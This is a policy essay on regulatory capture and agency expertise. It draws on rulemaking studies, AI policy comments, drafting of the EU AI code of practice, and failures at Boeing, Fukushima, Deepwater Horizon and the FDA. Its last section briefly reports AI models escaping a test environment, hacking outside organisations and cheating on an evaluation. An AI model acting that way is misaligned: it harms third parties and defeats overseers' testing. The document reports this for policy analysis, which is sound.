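*Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes how companies can also gain control in public, by submitting more material than anyone else can process. Wagner uses "information capture" only for this tactic, a narrower meaning than the one used here.

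Suppose an agency proposes a safety test for AI models, and five companies each file 600 pages on its statistical flaws. The agency must by law consider all 3,000 pages, at its own expense. Any point it overlooks could become grounds for a lawsuit, so each company has a reason to include everything. A consumer group with two analysts can't keep up and drops out. The agency is left with a one-sided record and a threat of lawsuits only from the companies, and nobody outside government points out which objections are trivial.

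This can happen even if officials are determined to resist industry and no company means to overwhelm them. In Hakenes and Schnabel's model, officials pretend to understand an argument to protect their careers, whereas in Wagner's account, they may understand every page and still run out of time. Hiring more experts would help an agency read the filings, but it wouldn't bring the consumer group back.

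*Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) measured how much industry and public interest groups took part when the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set limits on toxic air pollution from more than 100 industries. Before each proposal, industry had an average of 84 informal communications with the agency, compared with 0.7 for public interest groups. Industry then supplied about 81 per cent of the comments and public interest groups 4 per cent. Changes between the proposal and the final rule favoured industry by four to one. Disputes continued after publication, and the agency later amended about 70 per cent of the rules.

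The EPA scores near the top of Bednar's capacity index, so skilled staff do not prevent a lopsided flow of information. But the changes did not simply follow the volume of comments. Industry outnumbered public interest groups by about twenty to one in comments but only four to one in changes. Some of the changes may also have corrected the agency's mistakes about what a factory could do.

Wagner proposes several reforms. Courts could defer more to rules that drew balanced participation, and agencies could appoint advocates for groups that cannot afford to take part. Expert staff could draft early versions without pressure from lobbyists or the threat of a lawsuit. Regulators could also set companies against one another. This last idea might suit AI, because a rival laboratory is well placed to judge a competitor's claim that a test is impractical. It would fail where every company preferred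 no test.

### Whose comments change rules

In *Sweet-talking the fourth branch* (2006), Yackee examined 1,444 interest-group comments on 40 federal rules and found that they often changed the rules' content. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) compared business comments with others, using almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules. It found that business comments had an important influence on final rules, while other comments did not. That influence grew as business supplied a larger share of the comments.

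Business has a similar advantage when the White House reviews rules. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 rules that went through this review. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups had lobbied, but not when only public interest groups had. *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking* looked at a separate sample of 182 rulemakings and found that community groups and tribal governments were among the least likely to get the changes they asked for. Agencies were more likely to make substantive changes when public interest law organisations raised the same concerns, which suggests that expertise outside government matters too.

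Part of the business advantage probably comes from what the comments contain. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research in which individuals tended to send mass comments with little new information, while well-resourced groups filed huge comments that seemed intended to build a record for later litigation. *Why Comment?* (Kinnard, 2026) found that the Securities and Exchange Commission responded more to better comments from members of Congress, but no more to comments from powerful members. A skilled agency would ideally respond this way, although the study measured response by whether the final rule cited a comment.

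An agency can cite a comment without acting on it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) summarises Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two-thirds of the times agencies cited a comment, they did not change the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they had rejected, particularly from well-resourced groups, and Love argues that they did so to make their rules easier to defend in court. The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* reports a similar pattern for rules with large economic effects. Agencies changed something on 42 per cent of the issues commenters raised, but changed wording more readily than policy. They answered legal objections in the most detail but rarely changed policy because of them.

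The evidence of a business advantage is also more mixed than Yackee's work suggests. Tran and colleagues note that some earlier studies found little sign of it, and recent studies using automated text analysis have found at best weak links between what commenters request and what final rules contain. None of these studies measures whether the changes made the rules better. If a company shows that a proposed test would not work and the agency drops the test, the company has influenced the rule, but the public may also have gained.

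Officials could judge such claims more easily if independent groups confirmed or disputed them, but companies may fund groups that seem independent. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) compared companies' grants to non-profits, which are legal but hard to see, with comments on federal rules from 2003 to 2016. Soon after a company gave money to a non-profit, the non-profit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company, and its comments more closely resembled the company's. A regulator may therefore mistake a funded non-profit's comment for independent support. Technical skill would not reveal the funding, but a disclosure requirement would.

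### Comments on AI policy

Tran and colleagues tested whether AI companies dominate the evidence in public comments. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal dockets, which are the public files for a proposed rule or a request for information. They excluded comments shorter than two pages, mass-campaign letters and extra attachments, leaving 2,664. They then used language models to extract the sources each comment cited. Checked against hand-labelled comments, the models found 81 to 90 per cent of the citations, and about a fifth of what they extracted was wrong.

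Business comments cited less evidence than comments of the same length from any other kind of organisation. The first column below gives the number of citations the study's model predicts for a comment of typical length. The other two compare how often each group cited research articles and legal sources, with business set at 1.

| Commenter | Citations in a typical-length comment | Research articles | Legal sources |
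|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Businesses | 4.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Government bodies | 8.6 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| Civil society | 9.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Universities | 9.6 | 8.2 | 1.2 |

Universities, government bodies and civil society groups all cited clearly more research than businesses, which mostly cited websites. Civil society groups and trade associations cited more law than businesses, but the differences for universities and government bodies could be due to chance. Trade associations often represent the same companies, so Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which firms describe their experience and their associations make the legal case.

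These results count against the idea that industry captures AI policy through comments alone. Companies' comments contain much less technical literature than universities' comments do, whereas they should contain more if companies were using it to overwhelm agencies. Businesses were also no more likely than other groups to cite their own work. Over half of all self-citations came from 38 commenters (13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations or coalitions). When businesses did cite their own research, 64 per cent of it had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38 per cent for universities.

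However, the study compares comments of equal length, while Wagner's concern is sheer volume. In the study's model, doubling a comment's length multiplies its citations by about 2.4, which is also the gap between businesses and universities. A business comment twice as long as a university's would therefore contain about as many sources. The study also leaves out extra attachments, which are part of what an agency would have to read.

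Citations are also a poor measure of what companies know. A company that reports the results of its own unpublished tests has nothing to cite, yet an official may learn more from those results than from 20 academic papers. Tran and colleagues mention a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, which found that they especially valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. Their study doesn't cover private meetings or the data that companies choose to withhold, so it can't detect capture through those routes. Many of the dockets have not led to regulation, and companies may save their best arguments for rules that would bind them.

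Tran and colleagues describe civil society groups as "honest brokers", who widen the choices before officials, and businesses as "issue advocates", who narrow them. The counts cannot support this distinction because they do not show whether a group's sources disagree with one another. A comment with 20 citations for one position is still advocacy. The categories also do not show who funded each non-profit, which work by Bertrand and colleagues suggests could matter.

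### How AI companies influence policy outside comments

In early 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, held 17 interviews with AI policy experts from government, research and civil society. None of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The researchers showed them a list of ways in which industry might influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. The number of interviews that raised each channel was:

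- agenda-setting, which means shaping the problems and solutions that officials consider (15)
- advocacy, such as private meetings, dinners and briefings (13)
- academic capture, through research funding and access to computing power (10)
- information management, which means withholding facts or releasing only helpful ones (9)
- status, when officials defer to technical experts and famous executives (7)
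- media capture (7)
- donations and gifts (4)
- information overload, the tactic that Wagner describes (1)
- procedural obstruction (1)

These numbers show how widely experts recognised a channel, not how much it changed policy. But the contrast between information management and information overload fits the findings of Tran and colleagues. Companies' control over what they disclose came up in nine interviews, and flooding in only one. In AI, the main problem seems to be missing information, such as what data a company used for training or the results of its internal tests. Limiting the length of comments would not help with that. A regulator would need staff who know what information to ask for and the power to demand it.

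Most of the experts interviewed did not think that industry had already captured US AI policy. They worried mainly about weak regulation or none, and only three interviews raised the possibility that companies might use rules to affect competition. One interviewee recalled that enforcers had failed to apply some rules to technology companies for as long as ten years, and gave the example of Facebook's racially targeted housing advertisements. Enforcers did not understand the advertisements and lacked the capacity to pursue them, so in this account technical weakness was enough to explain the inaction, without capture.

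A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies like to argue about technical details because they have better figures and can produce more of them. The staffer also said that extra technical staff in congressional offices, some in industry-funded posts, sometimes made the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. Those experts may have stopped harmful rules, or they may have adopted the industry's idea of what was reasonable. The public would gain in the first case and lose in the second, but an observer could not tell them apart from the bill alone, because it would be equally moderate in both.

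Federal policy has since moved towards the outcomes the experts feared, with voluntary testing and a voluntary safety pact in place of binding rules. In at least one case, industry's objections appear to have had a direct effect, through a phone call that no study of written comments would detect. According to Mondaq's *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't*, the White House dropped a planned order in 2026 after David Sacks, its former AI adviser, relayed Silicon Valley's objections by phone in the hours before the signing. The president said publicly that the order would hinder America's lead over China, an argument the experts had listed in 2024 as a form of agenda-setting.

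Industry has not kept to one position, however. *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (The Next Web, June 2026) reported that executives who had supported deregulation now wanted a formal framework, and that they found unpredictable export controls and restrictions on models more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed. Companies can want rules to make government more predictable, so a request for regulation is weak evidence of either capture or public spirit.

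### Safety arguments used against oversight

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines how companies can use safety research to set the agenda. It builds on the legal scholar Tim Wu's argument that software can reduce the burden of law by avoiding existing rules or changing future ones. Encryption, for example, protects privacy but may also help a company argue that its data falls outside privacy law. Safety tests can reveal dangers but may also encourage officials to rely on voluntary standards that the industry controls.

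One of Yew and Judge's examples is the claim that the science of testing AI is too young to support detailed law. Anthropic made this argument in its 2024 response to a California safety bill, warning against legislating "too prescriptively, too early". A year earlier, OpenAI had advised the US government to help testing practices mature. Yew and Judge argue that such claims promote voluntary commitments and make companies the authority on which tests count. They also describe companies seeking exemptions for the open models they release, and promoting automated alignment techniques in ways that obscure who is liable for harm.

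Yew and Judge do not claim that these techniques fail to protect anyone, or that companies are insincere. A law that fixed today's tests in detail could become harmful. But tests that are too immature for a legislature to rely on are also too immature to prove that a company's model is safe. An official who accepts that the tests are not ready for legislation should ask what the company is relying on when it releases the model. Asking the company to support a rule that takes effect once tests reach a stated standard would also help to distinguish caution from delay.

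The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* argues that concern about extreme risks has strengthened ties between governments and technology companies. It points out that most safety efforts have been voluntary and led by industry, and that the British and American testing institutes worked with companies such as Scale AI on their standards. Sacks made almost the opposite accusation in October 2025, when he called Anthropic's safety advocacy a "regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". Both critics infer a purpose from who might gain, the method that Carpenter and Moss reject in Stigler's work. Neither identifies a rule that industry influence made worse for the public.

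### The drafting of the EU code of practice

The European Union's AI Act sets broad duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, covering documentation, copyright and, for the most advanced models, serious risks. The EU's code of practice details how to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign and follow the code can more easily show that they comply with the law.

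Industry already had good access to the European Commission. An expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said 77 per cent of senior Commission members' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. The Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting of the code. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part and could comment on three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The companies that make the models also had separate workshops with the experts in charge. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in April 2025 that this gave industry privileged access, while other participants often had to submit questions online and vote on which ones the experts would answer.

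The separate workshops had a practical purpose, because only the companies could say how they would carry out a proposed test. But nobody else there could challenge what they said, so the workshops carried the same risk as the private contacts Yackee studied.

The first draft's list of serious risks included cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, manipulation, large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research. By the third draft, companies had to assess only the first four in every case, and harms to fundamental rights had moved to a list of risks to consider. Civil society groups objected strongly, and Reporters Without Borders left the process.

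A shorter list is defensible because tests for cyberattacks are easier to specify than tests for effects on a whole society. It would also have reduced the companies' work. But the AI Act defines systemic risk to include harm to fundamental rights, so making that category optional was hard to justify as a technical correction. The final code, published in July 2025, partly reversed the change. It keeps the same four mandatory risks but also requires companies to consider a broader set of possible harms, including harms to fundamental rights, when deciding what else to assess.

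The final code kept requirements for outside testing, which Google had criticised. Companies generally need independent evaluators for their most advanced models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they search for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. The second exception addresses a real shortage of evaluators, but gives companies little reason to help end it.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several others signed the code. Meta refused, saying it went beyond the AI Act, and xAI signed only its safety and security chapter. This mixed response makes it unlikely that the code simply reflects what the industry wanted. In *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, Shapiro (2012) would presume capture when an agency consistently adopts the policies companies favour, and the code doesn't fit that pattern. It doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's stricter test either, because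 nobody has shown that the workshops caused a particular change that left the public worse off.

The retreat on fundamental rights is still the most likely case of undue influence, and the retained testing requirement is the best evidence that the experts could resist pressure. Researchers would need to compare what companies said in the workshops with the drafters' reasons for each change to learn whether the companies caught errors or won concessions. A US agency has to answer significant objections in public when it issues a rule. The code's drafters had no equivalent duty under the AI Act, even though companies had more direct access to the process than a comment period would have given them.

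## Case histories from aviation, nuclear power, oil, medicines and cars

Official inquiries can uncover facts that comment records and career data don't show, because investigators can demand internal emails and ask officials what a company told them and how they responded. But governments usually set up inquiries only after something has gone badly wrong. Nobody investigates an aircraft that an overstretched regulator approved and that never crashed, so these cases show how oversight fails but not how often. Investigators also know the outcome, which can make a missed warning look clearer than it was at the time.

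### Deference: the Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two almost new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing all 346 people on board. The plane had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor, which gave false readings on both flights. The software forced the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

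The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the plane in 2017, but Boeing employees had done much of the checking. Under a programme that began in 2009, the FAA lets manufacturers' staff approve designs and inspect aircraft on its behalf while they remain on the company's payroll. Experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reviewed the certification and found that the FAA had left a high percentage of the approvals to Boeing (Joint Authorities Technical Review, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System*, 2019).

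Boeing knew more about the danger of MCAS than it told the FAA, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. In 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might mean more certification work and pilot training. A Boeing employee acting for the FAA agreed. In 2016 another employee in that role raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, but did not tell the FAA.

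Some of this silence broke no rule. For instance, Boeing had no duty to disclose the simulator result. But employees in this role were under pressure, much like the Gujarat auditors, who were paid by the plants they audited. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure".

Some information reached the FAA but not the people who needed it. In March 2016 Boeing redesigned MCAS to give it more control over the tail at low speeds. Hours later, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. According to the aviation news service AIN (2020), FAA flight-test staff did know, but key certification engineers told the Transportation Department's inspector general that they did not. Boeing had also scattered its description of MCAS across several documents and not updated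 some of them.

Better staffing might have helped. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that some engineers in the FAA's Boeing office had limited experience of key technical aspects of the plane, and that staff shortages may have kept specialists out of the review. The FAA also had very few experts in how people interact with machines, although the safety of MCAS depended on how quickly startled pilots reacted. A specialist might have noticed that Boeing's "addition" was something new.

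But expertise alone would not have been enough. The House investigators found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing, for example over lightning protection on the 787. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 49 per cent of respondents expected safety concerns to go unaddressed. In December 2018, after the first crash, the FAA estimated in a risk analysis that the 737 MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime unless Boeing fixed it. The FAA had warned pilots but let airlines keep flying the plane while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came three months after the estimate.

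The House investigators call the FAA's failure regulatory capture. "Information capture" describes the MCAS case more exactly, because most of the officials who might have objected did not understand the system. Boeing's 2013 plan nearly meets Carpenter and Moss's test, since it was a deliberate attempt to reduce scrutiny and plausibly contributed to the approval. Yet a 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general (DOT OIG) found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, which was poorly suited to adding new technology to an old design.

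Delegation is common in aviation, and the international reviewers did not consider it inherently unsafe. It gives regulators access to more expertise than they could employ. Before the review, the world had averaged only one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. Delegation works best for routine checks on familiar parts. The reviewers noted that other authorities do their own examinations of items that are critical or new, or that have caused trouble before. To do this, a regulator needs enough expertise to recognise what is new without relying on the company's description. An AI company could similarly describe a much more capable model as a minor update.

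### Inaction: Japan's nuclear regulator before Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and cut off its power, and three reactors melted down. Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO) owned the plant, and the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated it. An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament concluded that the disaster was man-made (NAIIC, 2012).

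According to the commission, both the regulator, NISA, and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. In 2008 TEPCO calculated that a tsunami might reach 15.7 metres, although the plant's defences assumed less than 6. It gave NISA this figure only four days before the disaster, but NISA already knew enough to demand better protection. World Nuclear News' *Fukushima a disaster 'Made in Japan'* notes that NISA had recommended some improvements but not required them, and TEPCO had not made them.

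Japanese officials also deferred to the industry when deciding whether to act. In the early 1990s, a government safety commission considered whether plants should prepare for a long loss of power. It decided they didn't need to, and asked the operators to write the justification. After the September 2001 attacks, American regulators made nuclear plants prepare for the loss of large parts of a site. NISA learned of these measures but did not pass them on to Japanese operators. The parliamentary commission thought the measures might have prevented the accident.

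The parliamentary commission on the Fukushima accident thought that a lack of expertise at NISA, Japan's nuclear regulator, had led to capture and delayed new rules. But NISA also belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and TEPCO, the plant's operator, resisted new rules because they might interrupt its operations and weaken its position in lawsuits. NISA knew about the flood risk, so ignorance cannot explain its failure to act, though a lack of expertise may explain why officials found it hard to answer TEPCO's arguments for delay. TEPCO could say that its own 2008 tsunami estimate rested on a disputed theory about where large earthquakes might occur, and it asked an engineering society to study the question further.

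The Onagawa plant, which belonged to another company and was closer to the earthquake, survived a tsunami of about 13 metres because its builders had chosen higher ground. Both plants had the same regulator, so the difference in their safety came mostly from the companies' own decisions.

### Inaction and deference: offshore drilling before Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, killing 11 workers on the Deepwater Horizon rig and causing an enormous oil spill. The regulator was the Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Interior Department. A presidential commission reported in *Deep Water* (2011) that the agency had left many critical drilling decisions to companies without reviewing them.

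The Minerals Management Service (MMS), which regulated offshore drilling, had no rule requiring a negative-pressure test, in which a crew lowers the pressure inside a well to see whether its cement seal holds. The crew at BP's Macondo well ran one but misread the result, which contributed greatly to the blowout. The agency also had no detailed requirements for testing the cement. It did require companies to show that their emergency equipment could cut through the drill pipe and seal the well, but the MMS engineer who approved BP's permit testified that he had not asked for this evidence.

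MMS lacked technical capacity. The Interior Department's own review found that 55 inspectors covered about 3,000 facilities in the Gulf. The agency's funding had stayed flat during two decades of rapid growth in deepwater drilling, according to ARCUS, an Arctic research organisation. Government Executive's *Federal oil rig inspectors hit for lapses preceding BP spill* (2010) describes a commission staff paper that criticised inspectors' outdated training and closeness to industry. Snow's *MMS shortcomings changed government response to Macondo well spill* (2010) reports that, after the blowout, the government had to bring in experts from oil companies and other agencies once it became clear how little MMS knew.

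But the agency failed to require precautions it did understand. In 1991 it proposed requiring companies to run formal safety-management programmes, which identify hazards and assign responsibility for them. The industry resisted, and the programmes stayed voluntary until after the disaster. Safety+Health's *Government, industry unprepared for risks* reports that the commission doubted whether the American Petroleum Institute could be relied on for safety standards, because it was the industry's main lobbyist and had fought such requirements for years.

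MMS also collected the government's oil revenue, which gave it a reason to encourage drilling. In a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book on capture, Christopher Carrigan argues that the agency's priorities reflected what elected politicians and much of the public wanted, not just industry control. The presidential commission partly agreed, tracing the weak oversight to years in which industry, members of Congress and several administrations had opposed or failed to support stronger rules and better funding. If so, the lack of expertise resulted partly from political choices, and more engineers would have faced the same opposition.

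### A partly harmful rule: early airbags

In the early 1980s only about one American driver in seven wore a seat belt, so the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wanted cars to protect people who did not wear one. Its 1984 rule required cars to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in a 30-mile-an-hour crash into a solid barrier. Carmakers could meet this test with airbags, but the bags had to inflate fast and with great force because an unbelted adult moves forward very quickly in a crash. That force could kill a child or small adult who was too close to the bag.

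By 2008 NHTSA had attributed more than 290 deaths to airbags that inflated in low-speed crashes. Well over half were children, and many victims were unbelted or wrongly restrained. A 1997 study by Elisa Braver and colleagues in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* found that passenger airbags reduced the risk of death in frontal crashes for adults but increased it by 34 per cent for children under ten.

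Airbags have saved tens of thousands of lives, so the rule doesn't count as harmful to the public overall. But it did harm children in front seats, partly because the unbelted test encouraged more forceful bags.

Carmakers had warned the agency about the danger. General Motors sold about 10,000 cars with airbags in the mid-1970s. It also ran tests with animals and child-sized dummies, and by 1979 it had told NHTSA that an inflating bag could seriously injure or kill a child close to it. But officials had good reason to be suspicious of these warnings, because the industry had fought airbag requirements for years. In 1971 Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca of Ford had lobbied President Nixon against them.

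When NHTSA issued the 1984 rule, it discussed the danger to children it had been warned about and concluded that manufacturers could reduce it through better design. This was reasonable, because General Motors had already built cars whose passenger bags inflated less forcefully in milder crashes. But the rule did not require a test with a child-sized dummy, so a company could pass without solving the problem. Carmakers share the blame, since they were free to run such tests themselves and use gentler designs where possible.

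Distrust of industry seems to have contributed to the mistake, but the agency failed mainly because it did not require a test when it received a credible warning. A regulator that can repeat a company's experiment does not have to decide whether to trust the company. When AI companies warn that a proposed rule would backfire, officials should likewise ask for the evidence and try to reproduce it, even if the companies have an obvious interest in defeating the rule.

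In 1997 NHTSA allowed an easier test for unbelted adults, and carmakers soon reduced the force of their airbags. The agency's Charles Kahane found in a 2006 evaluation that the redesigned bags reduced child passengers' risk of death in frontal crashes by 45 per cent compared with the earlier ones and protected adults about as well. The original test therefore probably demanded more force than most adults needed. Later rules added tests with dummies representing children and small women.

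### A counter-case: the US Food and Drug Administration

In September 1960 the drug company Merrell asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a newly hired doctor and pharmacologist. Under the law at the time, a drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the agency objected. Kelsey found the safety evidence inadequate and repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time.

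Merrell contacted the agency about 50 times to press for approval. Early in 1961 Kelsey read a report that thalidomide might damage nerves, and asked for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy. She had studied how drugs affect unborn animals, so she knew that a fetus might react differently from an adult. By the end of the year, doctors abroad had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. The drug harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but only about 17 in the United States, where Merrell had given it to doctors as part of a supposed trial.

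Kelsey's expertise helped her ask the right questions, but she did not discover that thalidomide caused birth defects. She could keep delaying approval because the law let her demand more evidence and her superiors supported her. Without that power, she could only have advised against the drug. In 1962 Congress strengthened the FDA's position by ending automatic approval and requiring companies to prove that new drugs worked.

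Critics soon argued that these requirements had made the agency too cautious. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the 1962 law had more than halved the number of new drugs without making them noticeably better. But the number had begun to fall before the law passed, so the law may not explain all of the decline. Officials may still have a reason to be too cautious, because they may face a public scandal if they approve a dangerous drug, while patients who die waiting for a good one may never know it could have saved them.

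The right amount of caution also depends on the disease. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat compared the harm from approving useless drugs with the harm from rejecting effective ones. They found that the usual statistical standard for approval was much too strict for deadly diseases with few treatments, such as pancreatic cancer, but too lax for some milder conditions.

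Another reason reviews were slow was that the FDA had too few reviewers. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees and use the money to hire more. In return, the agency agreed to meet deadlines for its decisions. Review times roughly halved over the following decade. The fees now provide about two-thirds of the budget for the FDA's human-drug programme, and the agency negotiates its performance goals with the industry every five years.

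Researchers disagree about whether this speed made drugs less safe. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues, in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), found that the FDA approved an unusually large number of drugs just before its deadlines. These drugs were more likely than others to need severe safety warnings or to leave the market later. This may be because reviewers took longest over the hardest cases, but then difficult drugs should also be common among those approved after the deadline. FDA staff had disputed the data behind an earlier version of the finding.

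Mary Olson found that drugs with faster reviews had more serious side effects, while Henry Grabowski and Richard Wang found no such link. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the fee system had saved patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life by giving them earlier access to drugs. They put the losses from unsafe drugs at no more than about 56,000 years, so by their estimate the system did more good than harm.

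The evidence against deadlines is therefore stronger than the evidence against industry money. But for the fee system's first ten years, the FDA could not spend the fees on monitoring drugs already on sale, though such monitoring protects patients as much as a careful review does. When a trial in 2000 suggested that the painkiller Vioxx increased the risk of heart attacks, the FDA spent more than a year negotiating a new label with its maker, Merck. The agency could not order label changes until Congress gave it that power in 2007. An AI regulator that relied on industry fees would need to be free to spend them on monitoring models after release.

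In 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm for Alzheimer's disease, although its statisticians objected and none of its 11 outside advisers had supported treating the main trial as proof that the drug worked. Congressional investigators later criticised how closely the agency had worked with the manufacturer, Biogen. The FDA had plenty of expertise, so the approval more likely reflects a problem with independence or judgement.

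### Did engineers, powers or independence change decisions?

Japan offers the best evidence that independence and new powers can change decisions before an agency gains many engineers. In September 2012 Japan replaced its nuclear regulator, NISA, with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which sat outside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Parliament let the new agency apply new standards to existing reactors, a power NISA had lacked. Most of its first staff came from the bodies it replaced, yet by July 2013 it had issued much stricter standards. It did not absorb the government's separate technical safety organisation, which had several hundred specialists, until March 2014.

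The authority has since made decisions that NISA would probably have avoided. In 2019 it refused to extend a deadline for building facilities to cope with terrorist attacks, and a power company had to shut down a reactor the next year. In 2024 it rejected an application to restart a reactor at Tsuruga because the operator could not rule out an active fault underneath. By the end of that year, only 14 of the 54 reactors Japan had before the disaster were back in operation.

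Public anger may explain part of this change, since any regulator would have found it easier to be strict after Fukushima. Courts and local governments also kept some reactors closed. Strictness also has drawbacks. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that higher electricity prices after the shutdowns caused more deaths than the accident, because people heated their homes less. The new regulator still needed more skill and power. In 2016 the International Atomic Energy Agency urged it to recruit and train more specialists, and urged Japan to change the law to allow more effective inspections. A new inspection system began in 2020.

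The American offshore reforms followed a similar order. By October 2010, six months after the blowout, the Interior Department required negative-pressure tests and had made safety-management programmes compulsory. It could do this before rebuilding its workforce because the disaster had shown which rules were missing and weakened opposition to them. The department then separated revenue collection from regulation and, in 2011, created a safety bureau independent of the office that leased drilling areas. Congress also allowed higher pay for engineers.

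Changing how the agency worked took longer. The Government Accountability Office found in 2016 that the safety bureau still used investigation procedures from before the disaster and had made limited progress in enforcement. Better pay and a separate bureau also did not protect the rules from a change of government. In 2019 a new administration relaxed parts of a well-safety rule that the previous one had issued in 2016.

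To address the MCAS problem, Congress passed a law in 2020 that requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can control a plane without the pilot, and bars them from interfering with employees who act for the agency. In November 2019 the FAA had already stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX planes, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. These certificates confirm that a finished plane matches its approved design and is safe to fly, so stopping Boeing from issuing them would not have caught a flaw in the design itself.

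The FAA also missed at least one manufacturing fault. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, two months after Boeing had delivered the plane. Accident investigators found that Boeing had not properly refitted the four bolts meant to hold the panel, and that FAA oversight of such work was ineffective, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026). The FAA was issuing all final certificates for the 737 MAX by then, so it must have approved this plane itself.

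The FAA carried out more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers in three years, when its policy required 54, according to DOT OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024). But final assembly of the 737 and 787 involves more than 6,800 processes, and inspectors often relied on their own experience, which was sometimes narrow, to choose what to audit. They seldom visited outside the weekday first shift, and they had not asked for Boeing's data on which areas and shifts at its 787 plant had the most faulty work. The FAA's database recorded a process only if an inspector found a problem, so managers could not tell which processes inspectors had already checked. As in Gujarat, extra inspections achieved little without good information about where to send inspectors.

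After the panel blew out, the FAA limited Boeing to 38 new 737 MAX planes a month, which gave the company a strong financial reason to improve. The FAA has since raised the limit to 47. From September 2025 Boeing and the FAA took weekly turns issuing final safety certificates, and in July 2026 the FAA returned the job to Boeing because both had reported similar findings, according to *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026). This is encouraging, but the findings would also look similar if both sides missed the same faults, and Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing its work. A better test would be for government inspectors to recheck a random sample of planes that Boeing had already passed, as the engineering colleges did with auditors' readings in Gujarat.

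The FAA says its inspectors can now spend more time looking for defects earlier in production. Whether they do will depend on staffing and on what Boeing lets them see. Newsday reported in early 2026 that the inspector general had found staff shortages in a separate audit of the FAA's oversight of United Airlines. The inspector general also found that managers told inspectors to work remotely when they could not travel, although agency policy was to postpone such inspections. In November the inspector general opened a new audit of how well the FAA oversees aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers.

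## What government AI bodies and outside evaluators have done so far

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to cheat on the test they were taking. Days later, Anthropic said its own models had hacked three other organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026). Governments differed greatly in how they could respond. The European Union was about to gain the power to demand answers. American and British specialists could test models only if the companies agreed, and New York's new oversight office had no full-time staff.

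### The United States: expertise without independence

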